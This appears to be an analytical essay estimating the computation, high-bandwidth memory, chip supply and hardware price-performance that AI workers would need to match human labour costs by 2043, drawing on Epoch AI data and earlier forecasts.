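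Checking also takes human time. A supervisor paid 25 dollars an hour who spends 12 minutes reviewing each hour of an agent's work adds 5 dollars to the cost of that hour, more than three times the price of the Kimi K2.6 tokens. Some errors cost more than the wages saved, so an employer may prefer a person who fails less often even if the agent is cheaper on average.

Token prices also leave out the cost of physical work. A language model that plans a plumbing repair still needs a robot to carry it out, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set aside about a third of the 25 dollars for robots. Even for office work, most of the evidence comes from software development. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans attributes the surge in demand in early 2026 to that occupation alone.

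An AI worker that could do nearly all human work might need a much larger model. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Kimi K2.6 scores 152 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the leader in September 2026, scores 166. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so Kimi K2.6 is roughly a year behind, but no leading model can do nearly all human work either. A model with 100 times as many active parameters that processed the same number of tokens would need about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If it also processed ten times as many tokens per hour of work, it would need 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and computing would cost about 150 dollars an hour at the 2023 rate. A requirement of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would be about 17,000 times what the agent in the example uses. Existing systems therefore make very high estimates less plausible, but they do not rule out a requirement well above today's.

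### Training runs so far

The largest training run known to Epoch AI produced xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Developers of closed models disclose little, and Epoch AI has limited data on them after early 2025, so larger runs may well have taken place since.

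Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation implies a total of 10²⁴ FLOP over thirty years of human life. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much, yet it did not make AI transformative. Either the brain learns more efficiently than present methods, or evolution provided much of what AI has to learn in training, or the brain performs more computation than Carlsmith thinks. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's lower estimate for training, 10³⁰ FLOP, is 2,000 times the computation used for Grok 4. Fivefold annual growth would close that gap in under five years and reach their higher estimate of 10³⁵ FLOP in about twelve. Such growth would require enormous increases in spending and power, so the twelve-year extrapolation in particular is not a forecast.

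At the 2023 price, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost about 140 billion dollars. That is 140 dollars an hour if the run yields the billion hours of work that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect, but 14 cents an hour if it yields a trillion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI now serves around a billion people, which makes a billion hours look low. If each of them used one model for an hour a week, that model would reach about a billion hours of use in its first week. An hour of chat is not an hour of paid work, but the software can be copied just as easily for either purpose.

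### Algorithmic efficiency

Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability, but this gain, called algorithmic efficiency, is difficult to isolate. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level chosen. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Removing the effect of cheaper hardware leaves at least a sixfold decline a year, which still reflects changes in profit margins and in how fully companies use their chips, as well as better algorithms.

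Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, in *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference?*, tried to separate technical progress from other factors. The online discussion of their work describes a rerun of the analysis on three other tests, which gave broadly similar but much noisier results. With one method, progress looked slower on scientific programming and faster at the upper end of a test of difficult science questions, where there were only two data points. Any single estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends a good deal on the test and method used.

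Efficiency would have to improve by a factor of only about 1.5 a year to cut the computation per worker 1,000-fold in the sixteen years to 2043. A 100,000-fold cut, from 10²⁰ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, would take a factor of about two a year. Costs have recently fallen much faster than either rate, but only for things that models can already do, and nobody can measure how quickly the cost of an ability is falling before some model has it. Costs may also fall fastest soon after a new ability appears, when developers have made little effort to reduce them, in which case the fastest declines would not last sixteen years.

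### Could training runs reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030?

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether the computation used in training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then if companies chose to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Such a run would use about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2 by about the same factor. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow, assuming that a run could last two to nine months.

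| Constraint | Expected supply or limit by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | delays within and between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

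Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. That cluster needed 27 megawatts, or 1.7 kilowatts per chip counting the whole installation. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much computation, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, eight-bit numbers to double the arithmetic per watt, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

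It then estimated how much power one company could get. US data centres of all kinds had about 40 gigawatts of capacity. At 15% annual growth, they would have about 90 by 2030. Other computing would use 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company held a third of this and put 80% of its share into one run, the run would have 8 gigawatts.

Epoch AI based its chip estimate on planned expansions of memory production and advanced packaging, the two bottlenecks at the time. After dividing the output between companies and setting some aside for inference, it estimated that 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for training, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

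For data, it started with the roughly 500 trillion words of unique text on the indexed web, allowed for growth of 50% by 2030, and estimated that images, video and sound might triple the total. It then adjusted for quality and for how often a developer can reuse the same data. The range in the table is 50-fold for data but more than 3,000-fold for computation, because a larger data set also justifies a larger model.

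Latency limits how fast a model can be trained, and adding chips alone cannot remove that limit. A training run processes data in batches, and each batch has to pass forward and backward through the network before the next can begin. Developers can make the batches bigger, but beyond a certain size the extra data improves the model less and less. Training a very large model therefore takes a long sequence of batches, each with an unavoidable delay.

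### How the 2024 assumptions have held up

Training computation has so far grown about fourfold a year. Growth at that rate from GPT-4 in March 2023 gives about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, which matches the size and release date of Grok 4. If this growth continued, training runs would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP late in 2029.

Two technical assumptions also look sound. One is the use of eight-bit numbers in training, which is now common at the major companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The other is Epoch AI's assumption that the energy efficiency of chips would improve by a factor of 1.28 a year; *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a factor of 1.34 a year for leading AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* also projects, by extending its own trends, that the largest machine in June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts of power, more than the 6 gigawatts that the 2024 calculation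 requires.

The assumption about one company's share has proved less accurate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI split its computing that year about evenly between inference and research and development, and in 2024 most of its research computing went to experiments instead of final training runs. One run could therefore have used at most 5% to 8% of the world total. The 2024 calculation allowed 26% of US capacity, which is still a much larger amount even though US capacity is smaller than the world total.

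Faster construction could make up for the smaller share. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, about as much power as the 2024 calculation expected the largest company to have in 2030. The total computing power of its chips quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, reaching the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. A nine-month training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 9 million, five times as many. OpenAI could have that many in 2027 if its computing power kept quadrupling each year, but it would have to stop serving customers to use them all for training.

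The limits on data and latency are largely untested. Grok 4's training run was more than 100 times smaller than the lowest estimate of the data limit and 6,000 times smaller than the lowest estimate of the latency limit. The 2024 conclusion about power and chips still looks reasonable, provided that the leading companies keep growing faster than the industry. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be only five times smaller than the 10³⁰ FLOP that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders derive from a human lifetime.

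### The reference workforce and the installed base

Inference is a larger problem than training if each worker needs a lot of computation. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. New chips take time to install, so only 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were probably operating. The total sold had tripled in a year, so about 13 million of the 20 million were new. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity sold each year grows about 2.5 times annually, so sales in 2026 should add roughly 33 million H100-equivalents and bring the total to about 50 million by the end of the year.

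The next table compares these totals with the reference workforce of 250 million AI workers. As before, each H100-equivalent counts as 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s.

| FLOP/s per worker | FLOP/s for the workforce | H100-equivalents | Multiple of end-2025 total | Multiple of projected end-2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 250 million | 12.5 | 5 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 billion | 125 | 50 |
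| 10¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 250 billion | 12,500 | 5,000 |

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per worker, the reference workforce would need about five times the chips the world is likely to have by the end of 2026. At 10¹⁸, it would need about 5,000 times as many as the world is likely to have then. All the totals assume that the workforce gets every chip, but existing chips also train models, recommend videos and do other work.

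Today's agents need less computation than any row of the table lists. With 25,000 input tokens per request, 250 million agents running Kimi K2.6 would need about 12 million H100-equivalents, roughly what the world had in operation at the end of 2025. With 128,000 input tokens, they would need about 140 million. The chips to run a workforce of current agents therefore exist or could exist within a few years, but no current agent can do the work.

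H100-equivalents are also a poor measure of how many agents a chip can serve. Epoch AI calculates them from a chip's specified peak eight-bit arithmetic, but an agent with a long context depends heavily on memory. In the Artificial Analysis test, the GB300 served about 40 times as many agents as the H200, although it does only about two and a half times as much eight-bit arithmetic. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that the world's eight-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, while its capacity to run agents, measured by an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, had grown 4.6 times. Some of this gain may be hard to repeat, because part of the GB300 system's advantage comes from a new design that links 72 chips in a rack.

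### Demand for tokens

Demand from other users could keep AI labour expensive even as the stock of chips grows. In May 2026, Epoch AI compared the number of tokens the world could produce with the number people might want. It estimated that GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, depending on the length of the context. It expected this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year.

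It had no direct measure of demand, so it used indirect ones. There are about 30 million software engineers, and a 2025 survey found that about 47% of developers used AI daily. If all the daily users consumed as many tokens as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, and an estimate for all providers shows similar growth. At those rates, demand would soon overtake supply, first for agents with long contexts, for which the higher estimate of demand was already eight times what the chips in the calculation could supply.

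Epoch AI calls the comparison highly uncertain. The token counts combine small models with large ones, and providers changed their prices during the period. More efficient models also make each task cheaper but create new uses. Evans regards the shortage as temporary, because a trillion dollars or more of data-centre investment is coming and inference is rapidly becoming more efficient. But there were signs of scarcity in 2026. Anthropic reduced how much customers could use at peak hours, and the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30%.

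A chip shortage affects human-cost parity because customers pay the market price, which can rise well above the cost of the hardware. Epoch AI expects most everyday users to move to smaller models in a shortage, while the largest models go to the work that pays best. An AI that could replace an engineer might then cost nearly as much as the engineer during the shortage, even if its computing cost a few dollars an hour.

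## Memory: how much each AI worker needs and how much can be made

So far, we have calculated the number of chips a workforce needs by dividing its total FLOP/s by the useful speed of one chip. This works only if data reaches the arithmetic units in time, which it usually does not when a language model writes text. A chip's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has to hold the model's parameters, also called weights, and a record of everything each agent has read and written. The chip has to read the weights and much of that record again for every new token. It can therefore run out of memory for more agents while most of its arithmetic units are idle.

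### Capacity and bandwidth

Engineers call the record the key-value cache. For each token in the context, each layer of the network stores a key, which later tokens use to judge whether the earlier token is relevant, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. Keeping these saves the model from processing the whole context again each time it writes a token. A layer usually has several sets of keys and values, called heads, so in the standard design:

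Cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, applies this to Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. It has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, at two bytes each, so every token of context takes 327,680 bytes. A context of 128,000 tokens takes 42 gigabytes, and a context of a million takes 328 gigabytes, more than four H100s can hold. The weights take another 140 gigabytes. For a group of agents that share one copy of a model:

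Memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter + agents × tokens of context × cache per token

Speed depends on bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. At each step, the chips read the weights once and the cache of every agent, and write one token for each agent. The upper limit is therefore:

Tokens per second for each agent = bandwidth ÷ (bytes of weights + agents × bytes of cache per agent)

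An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second from memory. Two of them can hold Llama-3-70B and need 21 milliseconds to read its weights for each token, so a single user with a short context gets at most 48 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token takes about 0.07 milliseconds. An H100 can do about 295 16-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but generating text for one user requires only one operation per byte.

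Serving many users together solves part of this problem, because one reading of the weights then produces a token for each of them. Singh calculates that about 295 users would be enough to keep an H100's arithmetic units busy. But each user has a separate cache, so the time spent reading caches grows in proportion to the number of users. With long contexts, the caches can take up more memory than the weights, and adding users then does little to raise total tokens per second.

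### How many agents one accelerator can serve

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. Most of the 1.6 trillion take up half a byte each, so the weights need roughly 850 gigabytes of memory. Two servers with a total of 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, which leaves about 430 gigabytes for caches.

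The model compresses its cache by merging every four tokens into one entry in about half of its layers, and every 128 in the rest. The published settings imply a cache of about 4.9 kilobytes per token. DeepSeek puts this at roughly 2% of what a common design with eight key-value heads and 16-bit numbers would need at a context of a million tokens. The table compares the two designs on 16 H100s.

| Cache design | Context (tokens) | Cache per agent (GB) | Agents on 16 H100s | Agents per H100 | Total memory per agent (GB) |
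|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 128,000 | 0.63 | 680 | 43 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 million | 4.9 | 87 | 5 | 15 |
| Common design | 128,000 | 32 | 13 | 0.8 | 98 |
| Common design | 1 million | 250 | 1 | 0.06 | 1,280 |

An agent running alone would need enough memory for all 850 gigabytes of the model's weights. When 680 agents share one copy of the weights, each agent's share is 1.25 gigabytes. Each agent also needs 0.63 gigabytes for its own context, regardless of how many agents share the weights.

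Bandwidth is not the main problem in this example. An H100 can read its entire memory in 24 milliseconds, so even if the model read everything at every step, each agent could generate 42 tokens a second, above the 35 that users find acceptable. In practice the model reads less, because many of its layers use only the most relevant entries.

At the shorter context, computing speed limits the number of agents per chip about as much as memory does. An agent that reads, writes and reuses stored results at the same rates as in the Kimi K2.6 example needs about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. One H100 could supply 49 such agents, while the memory calculation gives 43. The real number would be lower than either because reading new input and writing output compete for the same chip. At a million tokens, memory is clearly the tighter limit.

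These are best cases because they leave out delays in communication between chips and the memory needed for intermediate results. In the Artificial Analysis test, even an H200 served only 1.4 agents.

Reusing a cache also takes memory. An agent often pauses while a program runs or a person replies, and the system must store its cache until it resumes or compute it again. *FlashAccel* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, on one H100. The weights leave 16 gigabytes free, enough for the caches of eight users with contexts of 8,000 tokens, so a ninth user's cache would displace someone else's. The paper cites earlier research in which efficient reuse took up to four times as much cache memory.

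### Ways to need less memory

The simplest way to save memory is to store numbers less precisely. Going from 16 bits to four cuts both the space and the reading time by three quarters. Singh finds that with simple methods, quality falls faster below four bits, though more careful methods can go lower. Some systems also discard tokens that seem unimportant, but performance can collapse when a task depends on a discarded passage.

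Other methods save memory without losing information. Early systems reserved space for the longest context a user might need and wasted 60% to 80% of their cache memory. Allocating memory in small blocks reduces the waste to less than 4%. If thousands of agents start from the same instructions, the system can store the cache for those instructions once.

Sparse models reduce arithmetic more than they reduce memory needs. In each layer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sends a token to only 6 of 384 groups of parameters, called experts, but all 384 have to be in memory. The chips can skip reading most experts when they serve one agent, but with 680 agents each expert has an average of about 11 tokens to process at every step, so the chips read nearly the whole model.

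The largest savings have come from redesigning the cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) presents DeepSeek's next model, which shares cache entries between layers and stores them in four bits. It keeps 890 bytes per token in high-bandwidth memory, 437 times less than DeepSeek's first model, so a context of a million tokens takes less than a gigabyte. The company measured this itself and acknowledges that the model trails much larger ones on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge, but the reduction shows that the common design was far from any physical minimum.

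Cheaper kinds of memory can hold data that the chip does not need immediately. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes keeping reusable caches in the server's ordinary memory or on solid-state drives. The connection to these is slower, so this works better for an agent that is waiting than for one that is writing. Researchers have also proposed new hardware. *FlashAccel* would add flash memory with a much faster connection than today's drives, and *TokenStack* (2026) would do some of the arithmetic inside the memory stacks, for the small part of the cache that agents use most.

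### Memory has grown more slowly than arithmetic

Nvidia's V100, its leading accelerator of 2017, could do 125 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and read 0.9 terabytes a second from memory. The H100 does arithmetic about eight times as fast but reads memory less than four times as fast. The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has since stopped widening, at least for eight-bit numbers. A GB300 has about two and a half times the H100's arithmetic speed and, at 8 terabytes a second, nearly two and a half times its bandwidth.

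TSMC expects computing capacity to grow moderately faster than memory bandwidth. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*, the company projects that the largest processor packages of 2029 will have 48 times the computing transistors and 34 times the memory bandwidth of a high-end 2024 package, with 24 memory stacks instead of eight. The projection assumes two stacked layers of computing chips. Because the lower layer can overheat, many designs use it for storage instead. Computing transistors would then grow only about 24-fold, and bandwidth would grow faster than computing capacity.

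### How HBM is made

HBM is DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, arranged in stacks. Manufacturers make DRAM chips on wafers, thin them, form thousands of tiny vertical connections through them, and stack about 8 to 16 on a base chip that handles communication with the processor. The many connections let the processor read a large number of bits from a stack at once, and the short distance the data travels saves energy.

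Micron, one of the three main manufacturers, says that HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM and that the ratio rises with each generation (S&P Global, 2026). The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* gives a ratio of roughly three, which could approach four with HBM4. Micron began shipping HBM4 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems in March 2026. The vertical connections and wide interface in HBM take up area that could otherwise store data. Stacking also wastes good chips, since one bad layer can spoil a whole stack. If each of 12 layers had a 98% chance of working, only 78% of stacks would work.

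The other two manufacturers are Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean. SK Hynix has more than half of the HBM market, according to Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*. It is hard to enter this market or expand in it quickly, because a new memory factory takes at least two years to build and equip, and the stacking and testing need separate plants. Micron's Singapore plant for this work was due to add supply from 2027, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025).

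Annual output is harder to establish. Megaobzor's *Ситуация с памятью в 2027 году станет гораздо хуже*, a Russian report that cites Business Times, forecasts that Samsung will supply 12 billion units of HBM in 2026 and 20 billion in 2027, and SK Hynix 18 billion and 24 billion. The report gives these figures in gigabytes, but they must be gigabits, which are an eighth as large. The two companies' total for 2026 is then 3.75 billion gigabytes. This is consistent with expected sales of roughly 33 million H100-equivalents that year, which would need 2.6 billion gigabytes at 80 each. Because SK Hynix makes more than half of the world's HBM, Micron can add at most about 0.75 billion gigabytes, so world output in 2026 is probably around 4 billion.

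### The shortage of 2026

HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same wafers. Each bit of HBM displaces three or more bits of ordinary memory, so moving production to HBM leaves less memory overall than would otherwise be made. All three companies acknowledge that they favour HBM, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. HBM is still in short supply. Micron had agreed the price and volume of its entire 2026 HBM supply before the year began, and analysts cited by Maruccia expect production to meet only about 60% of HBM demand at the end of 2027.

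Micron's finances suggest how much memory prices have risen. Micron's *MU Q4 2025 Earnings Call* reports revenue of 37.4 billion dollars and a gross margin of 41% for fiscal 2025. Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* reports that the company forecast revenue of about 50 billion dollars and a margin of about 86% for the last quarter of fiscal 2026 alone. At these margins, customers paid about 1.70 dollars for each dollar of production cost in fiscal 2025 and would pay about 7 dollars in the forecast quarter. Higher prices probably explain most of this fourfold rise, though cheaper production or a more profitable mix of products may explain part of it.

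The memory shortage also affects buyers of phones and PCs. Maruccia reports that some manufacturers have begun to ship lower-performance devices because of it, and that Micron closed its consumer brand, Crucial. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, mentions reports of hoarding by both street traders and large manufacturers. The shortage helps AI companies in one way, because expensive memory weakens demand for phones, which frees factory capacity for AI processors.

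Ordinary memory is unlikely to become plentiful soon. Megaobzor reports forecasts that supply will grow about 15% a year in 2027 and 2028 while demand grows 22% a year. At those rates, supply would fall another 11% relative to demand over the two years.

Forecasters disagree about how long the shortage will last:

- In July 2026, SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said that 2027 would be the worst year and that the shortage would last until at least 2030, according to Roach (2026), in *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*.
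- The consultancy Gartner also expects DRAM to remain tight through 2030, with no substantial relief from new capacity before 2028, according to Masters (2026), in *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*.
- In June 2026, Micron told investors only that conditions would stay tight beyond 2027.
- Hwang (2026), in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, considers 2028 the likely turning point, because a new group of factories will then be increasing production.
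- Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reports that investors have begun to worry about oversupply.

Kwak spoke on the day SK Hynix listed its shares on Nasdaq, and a memory company gains when customers and investors expect scarcity. The industry also has a history of sudden reversals. In early 2023 it held 31 weeks of unsold memory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, and manufacturers consider such gluts when deciding how many factories to build. A shortage through 2027 therefore seems likely, but predictions for 2030 depend mostly on whether spending on AI keeps rising. Even the longest of these forecasts ends more than a decade before 2043.

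### HBM for the reference workforce

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do not include a separate step for memory. Their production step covers chips and power, and they assume 50% utilisation, which is high for a model that is writing text. Under their own estimate of the brain's computation, omitting memory makes little difference, because a worker that needed 10²⁰ FLOP/s would occupy 100,000 H100s, which have far more memory than any plausible context would fill. The omission matters more if AI workers resemble today's agents, because memory can then determine how many chips they need.

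The next table compares the estimated HBM needed for 250 million workers with output of 4 billion gigabytes a year. Some rows start from the DeepSeek-V4-Pro example. Others start from the number of H100s a worker needs for arithmetic, since each H100 contains 80 gigabytes of HBM whether or not the worker fills it.

| What each worker needs | HBM per worker (GB) | HBM for the workforce (billion GB) | Years of output at the 2026 rate |
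|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 128,000 tokens | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1 million tokens | 15 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| One H100 (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | 80 | 20 | 5 |
| Common cache design, 128,000 tokens | 98 | 25 | 6 |
| Ten H100s (10¹⁶ FLOP/s) | 800 | 200 | 50 |
| A separate copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 850 | 210 | 53 |
| 1,000 H100s (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) | 80,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |

The row for separate copies covers the possibility that each AI worker needs its own weights, which estimates based on current agents leave out. Current agents can share one set of weights only because they keep what they learn about a job in their context. If AI workers had to learn as people do, through lasting changes to the network, each might need a separate set. Storing only the differences from a common model could reduce the memory needed, but nobody knows how large those differences would be for a worker with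 years of experience.

The totals are for all 250 million workers being active at once. Each is busy only half the time, so if employers spread the work evenly over the day and moved idle workers' caches to cheaper storage, the HBM needed would fall by up to half.

Output is also growing. In late 2025, Micron forecast that the HBM market would grow about 40% a year in value through 2028, and the plans attributed to Samsung and SK Hynix imply a 47% increase in volume from 2026 to 2027. If volume grew 40% a year, total production from 2026 onwards would pass 20 billion gigabytes in 2029 and 200 billion around 2035. At 20% a year, it would reach 200 billion in 2039. Enough HBM for workers that need 10¹⁶ FLOP/s could therefore be made before 2043, if growth continues that long and most of the HBM goes to those workers. For workers that need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, production through 2042 would come to only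 about 15% of the 20 trillion gigabytes in the last row, even with growth of 40% a year.

Sustaining 40% growth would be difficult. Memory makers' total wafer output may rise only about 12% a year in 2027 and 2028, according to Megaobzor, so much of the near-term growth in HBM has to come from wafers that would otherwise become ordinary DRAM. Once manufacturers have no more of these wafers to divert, HBM output can grow quickly only if they build new factories much faster or fit more bits on each wafer.

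## How much cheaper and more energy-efficient computation can become

At the 2023 prices that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed, an AI worker that needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would cost 250 dollars an hour to run, ten times the 25 dollars they treated as parity with a human worker. They expected price-performance, the computation that a dollar of hardware buys, to improve by a factor of 10 to 100 by 2043, which would be enough to close that gap. From this and their estimate of the brain's computation, they derived a 16% chance that running an AI worker would cost less than 25 dollars an hour by then. Chips have since improved at least as fast as they expected, but the 16% depends much more on how much computation a worker needs than on how fast chips improve.

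### The forecast from 2023

The forecast started from Nvidia's eight-accelerator servers. Between the A100 server of 2020 and the H100 server of 2023, peak speed rose 3.2-fold and the price rose 1.5-fold, so a dollar bought 2.1 times as much computation. That is about 27% a year, close to the 26% that Epoch AI had found for graphics processors between 2006 and 2021. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders trace the gain in speed to three changes:

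- The chips had about 50% more transistors, because TSMC could print them more densely.
- The clock ran about 40% faster, so the chips completed more cycles each second.
- Each transistor contributed about 50% more arithmetic per cycle, thanks to changes in design.

They expected transistor density to grow more slowly. Three earlier generations of TSMC's manufacturing process had each raised it by 74% to 88%, but the company forecast gains of 30% for its 2023 process and little more than 10% for its 2025 one. Transistors had also stopped getting cheaper, and the H100 server had slightly fewer of them per dollar than the A100 server. Gains from clock speed looked even less likely. It had fallen by a tenth in the previous generation, and chips have topped out at 1 to 5 gigahertz since the mid-2000s.

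Design looked more promising. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted about 80,000 transistors in an H100 for every 16-bit operation it completes in a cycle, so a chip built more narrowly for AI might manage with far fewer. But Google's TPU v4, built specifically for machine learning, was only about as efficient as the A100, which suggests that designers had already found the easy savings. A 50% gain from design every three years would compound to about sevenfold over 15 years. Extending the whole trend over the same period gives a 38-fold gain and leaves five years to make the resulting chips in quantity. They widened this estimate to a range of 10- to 100-fold.

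They also thought progress was already slowing, because price-performance had improved 4.1-fold in the previous step, from the V100 to the A100. Most of that apparent slowdown arises because Nvidia's quoted speeds for the A100 and H100 include sparsity, a feature that doubles peak speed and that the V100 lacked. Without sparsity, the earlier step was also about twofold.

### Accelerators since 2023

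Epoch AI reports that the performance per dollar of AI chips sold between early 2023 and the end of 2025 rose 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI corrects for inflation and weights each chip by the amount buyers spent on it. It also multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement.

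Price-performance grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. These three years contain only one change of generation, so they are a poor basis for a forecast to 2043, but a longer comparison gives the same average rate. Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, an improvement of 49% a year over nine years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a slower long-run trend, a doubling every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. Over 15 years, the slower trend would improve price-performance 64-fold and the faster one about 400-fold.

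Performance figures corrected for the number of bits still include some gains from lower precision. In Epoch AI's table, the GB200 offers 1.76 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at the H100's 2025 price, and the GB300 offers 2.33 times. Both chips count as about two and a half H100s in eight-bit arithmetic, so the GB300's lead must come from another number format. Nvidia gave it much faster four-bit arithmetic. For a model that runs in eight bits, the GB200 is the better guide. It provides about 2.2 times as much computation per dollar as an H100 did at its 2023 price, almost the same as the gain from the A100 to the H100.

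Tests with real software can show much larger gains. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed recorded coding sessions on different chips. On the open-weight model Qwen3.5, Nvidia's B300 delivered 12 times as much work per dollar as an H100. If the B300's arithmetic costs about as much as that of the closely related GB300, cheaper arithmetic explains a factor of roughly 2.3. The B300 used four-bit numbers, which could explain another factor of two if the H100 used eight-bit numbers. The remaining factor of about 2.6 would come from memory and software.

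Some of that last factor may reflect less software tuning for the older chip. Quilici and colleagues say of another model that programmers have not focused on tuning their software for the H100's generation. Software can also quickly change how chips compare. In August 2026, Nvidia's B200 and AMD's MI355X were level on one measure of performance per dollar until better software put the B200 ahead.

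Lower precision cannot keep making computation cheaper and more energy-efficient for much longer. Common number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to eight or four, and Epoch AI thinks developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025. Engineers can halve a four-bit format only twice before each number is a single bit.

Advanced packaging can make each unit more powerful and shorten the distance that data travels. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do this by joining two large pieces of silicon, but the buyer still pays for both pieces. TSMC projects that the largest packages of 2029 will hold 48 times as many computing transistors as a 2024 package, but that does not imply a 48-fold fall in cost.

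Prices could also fall without any technical progress. Google's TPU v6e provides 5.88 times as much computation per dollar as an H100, and two and a half times as much as a GB300. Epoch AI warns that this comparison overstates Google's advantage, because the TPU figure is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the figures for Nvidia's chips include Nvidia's large profit. If competition reduced that profit, buyers might gain roughly another factor of two, but only once. Scarcity raises prices, as it did for GPU rentals in 2026.

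### Why switching a transistor takes energy

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculate that an H100 bought for 30,000 dollars uses about 3,000 dollars' worth of electricity in five years. Electricity is thus a minor expense while chips are dear. If chips became 100 times cheaper and used as much power as before, however, it would be nearly the whole cost. Large reductions in the cost of AI labour therefore require more computation per joule as well as cheaper chips. (CMOS is the standard way to build digital circuits from silicon transistors.)

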